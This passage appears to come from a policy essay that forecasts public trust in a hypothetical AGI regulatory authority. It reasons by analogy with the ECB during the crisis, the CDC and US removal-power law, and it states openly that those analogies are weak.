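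If an AGI authority halted or rationed a system that people depend on, trust in it would probably fall, as trust in the ECB did in the crisis. The fall would be largest where people lost jobs or medical care, and trust could take years to recover. Insulation wouldn't be the main cause of the fall, but it would remove the chance of a fresh start after an election. Insulation might also let the authority make an unpopular decision that prevented something much worse.

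If politicians can dismiss an AGI authority's leaders and openly use that power to change its decisions, trust in it will probably divide by party, as trust in the CDC did. This is the most likely outcome in the United States for a body with real power over AI, given *Slaughter* and people's already partisan views of the government's ability to regulate AI. A president could avoid this division by not interfering with the experts, as earlier presidents mostly did with the CDC's vaccine advice, but the law would not require such restraint.

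All of these forecasts rest on weak analogies. The forecast for licensing is the most reliable because it draws on several experiments and a familiar kind of regulator. The forecast for a halt relies heavily on one bank in one crisis, and the forecast for political control relies heavily on one American agency over less than two years. None of these bodies controlled a technology that could replace a large share of workers, and replacing that many workers could affect trust in every institution at once.

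People may also ask AI systems whether the authority deserves their trust. The companies it regulates would have built many of those systems, or the authority might run them itself. No central bank, court or drug regulator has been in that position, so how it would affect trust is almost entirely a guess.
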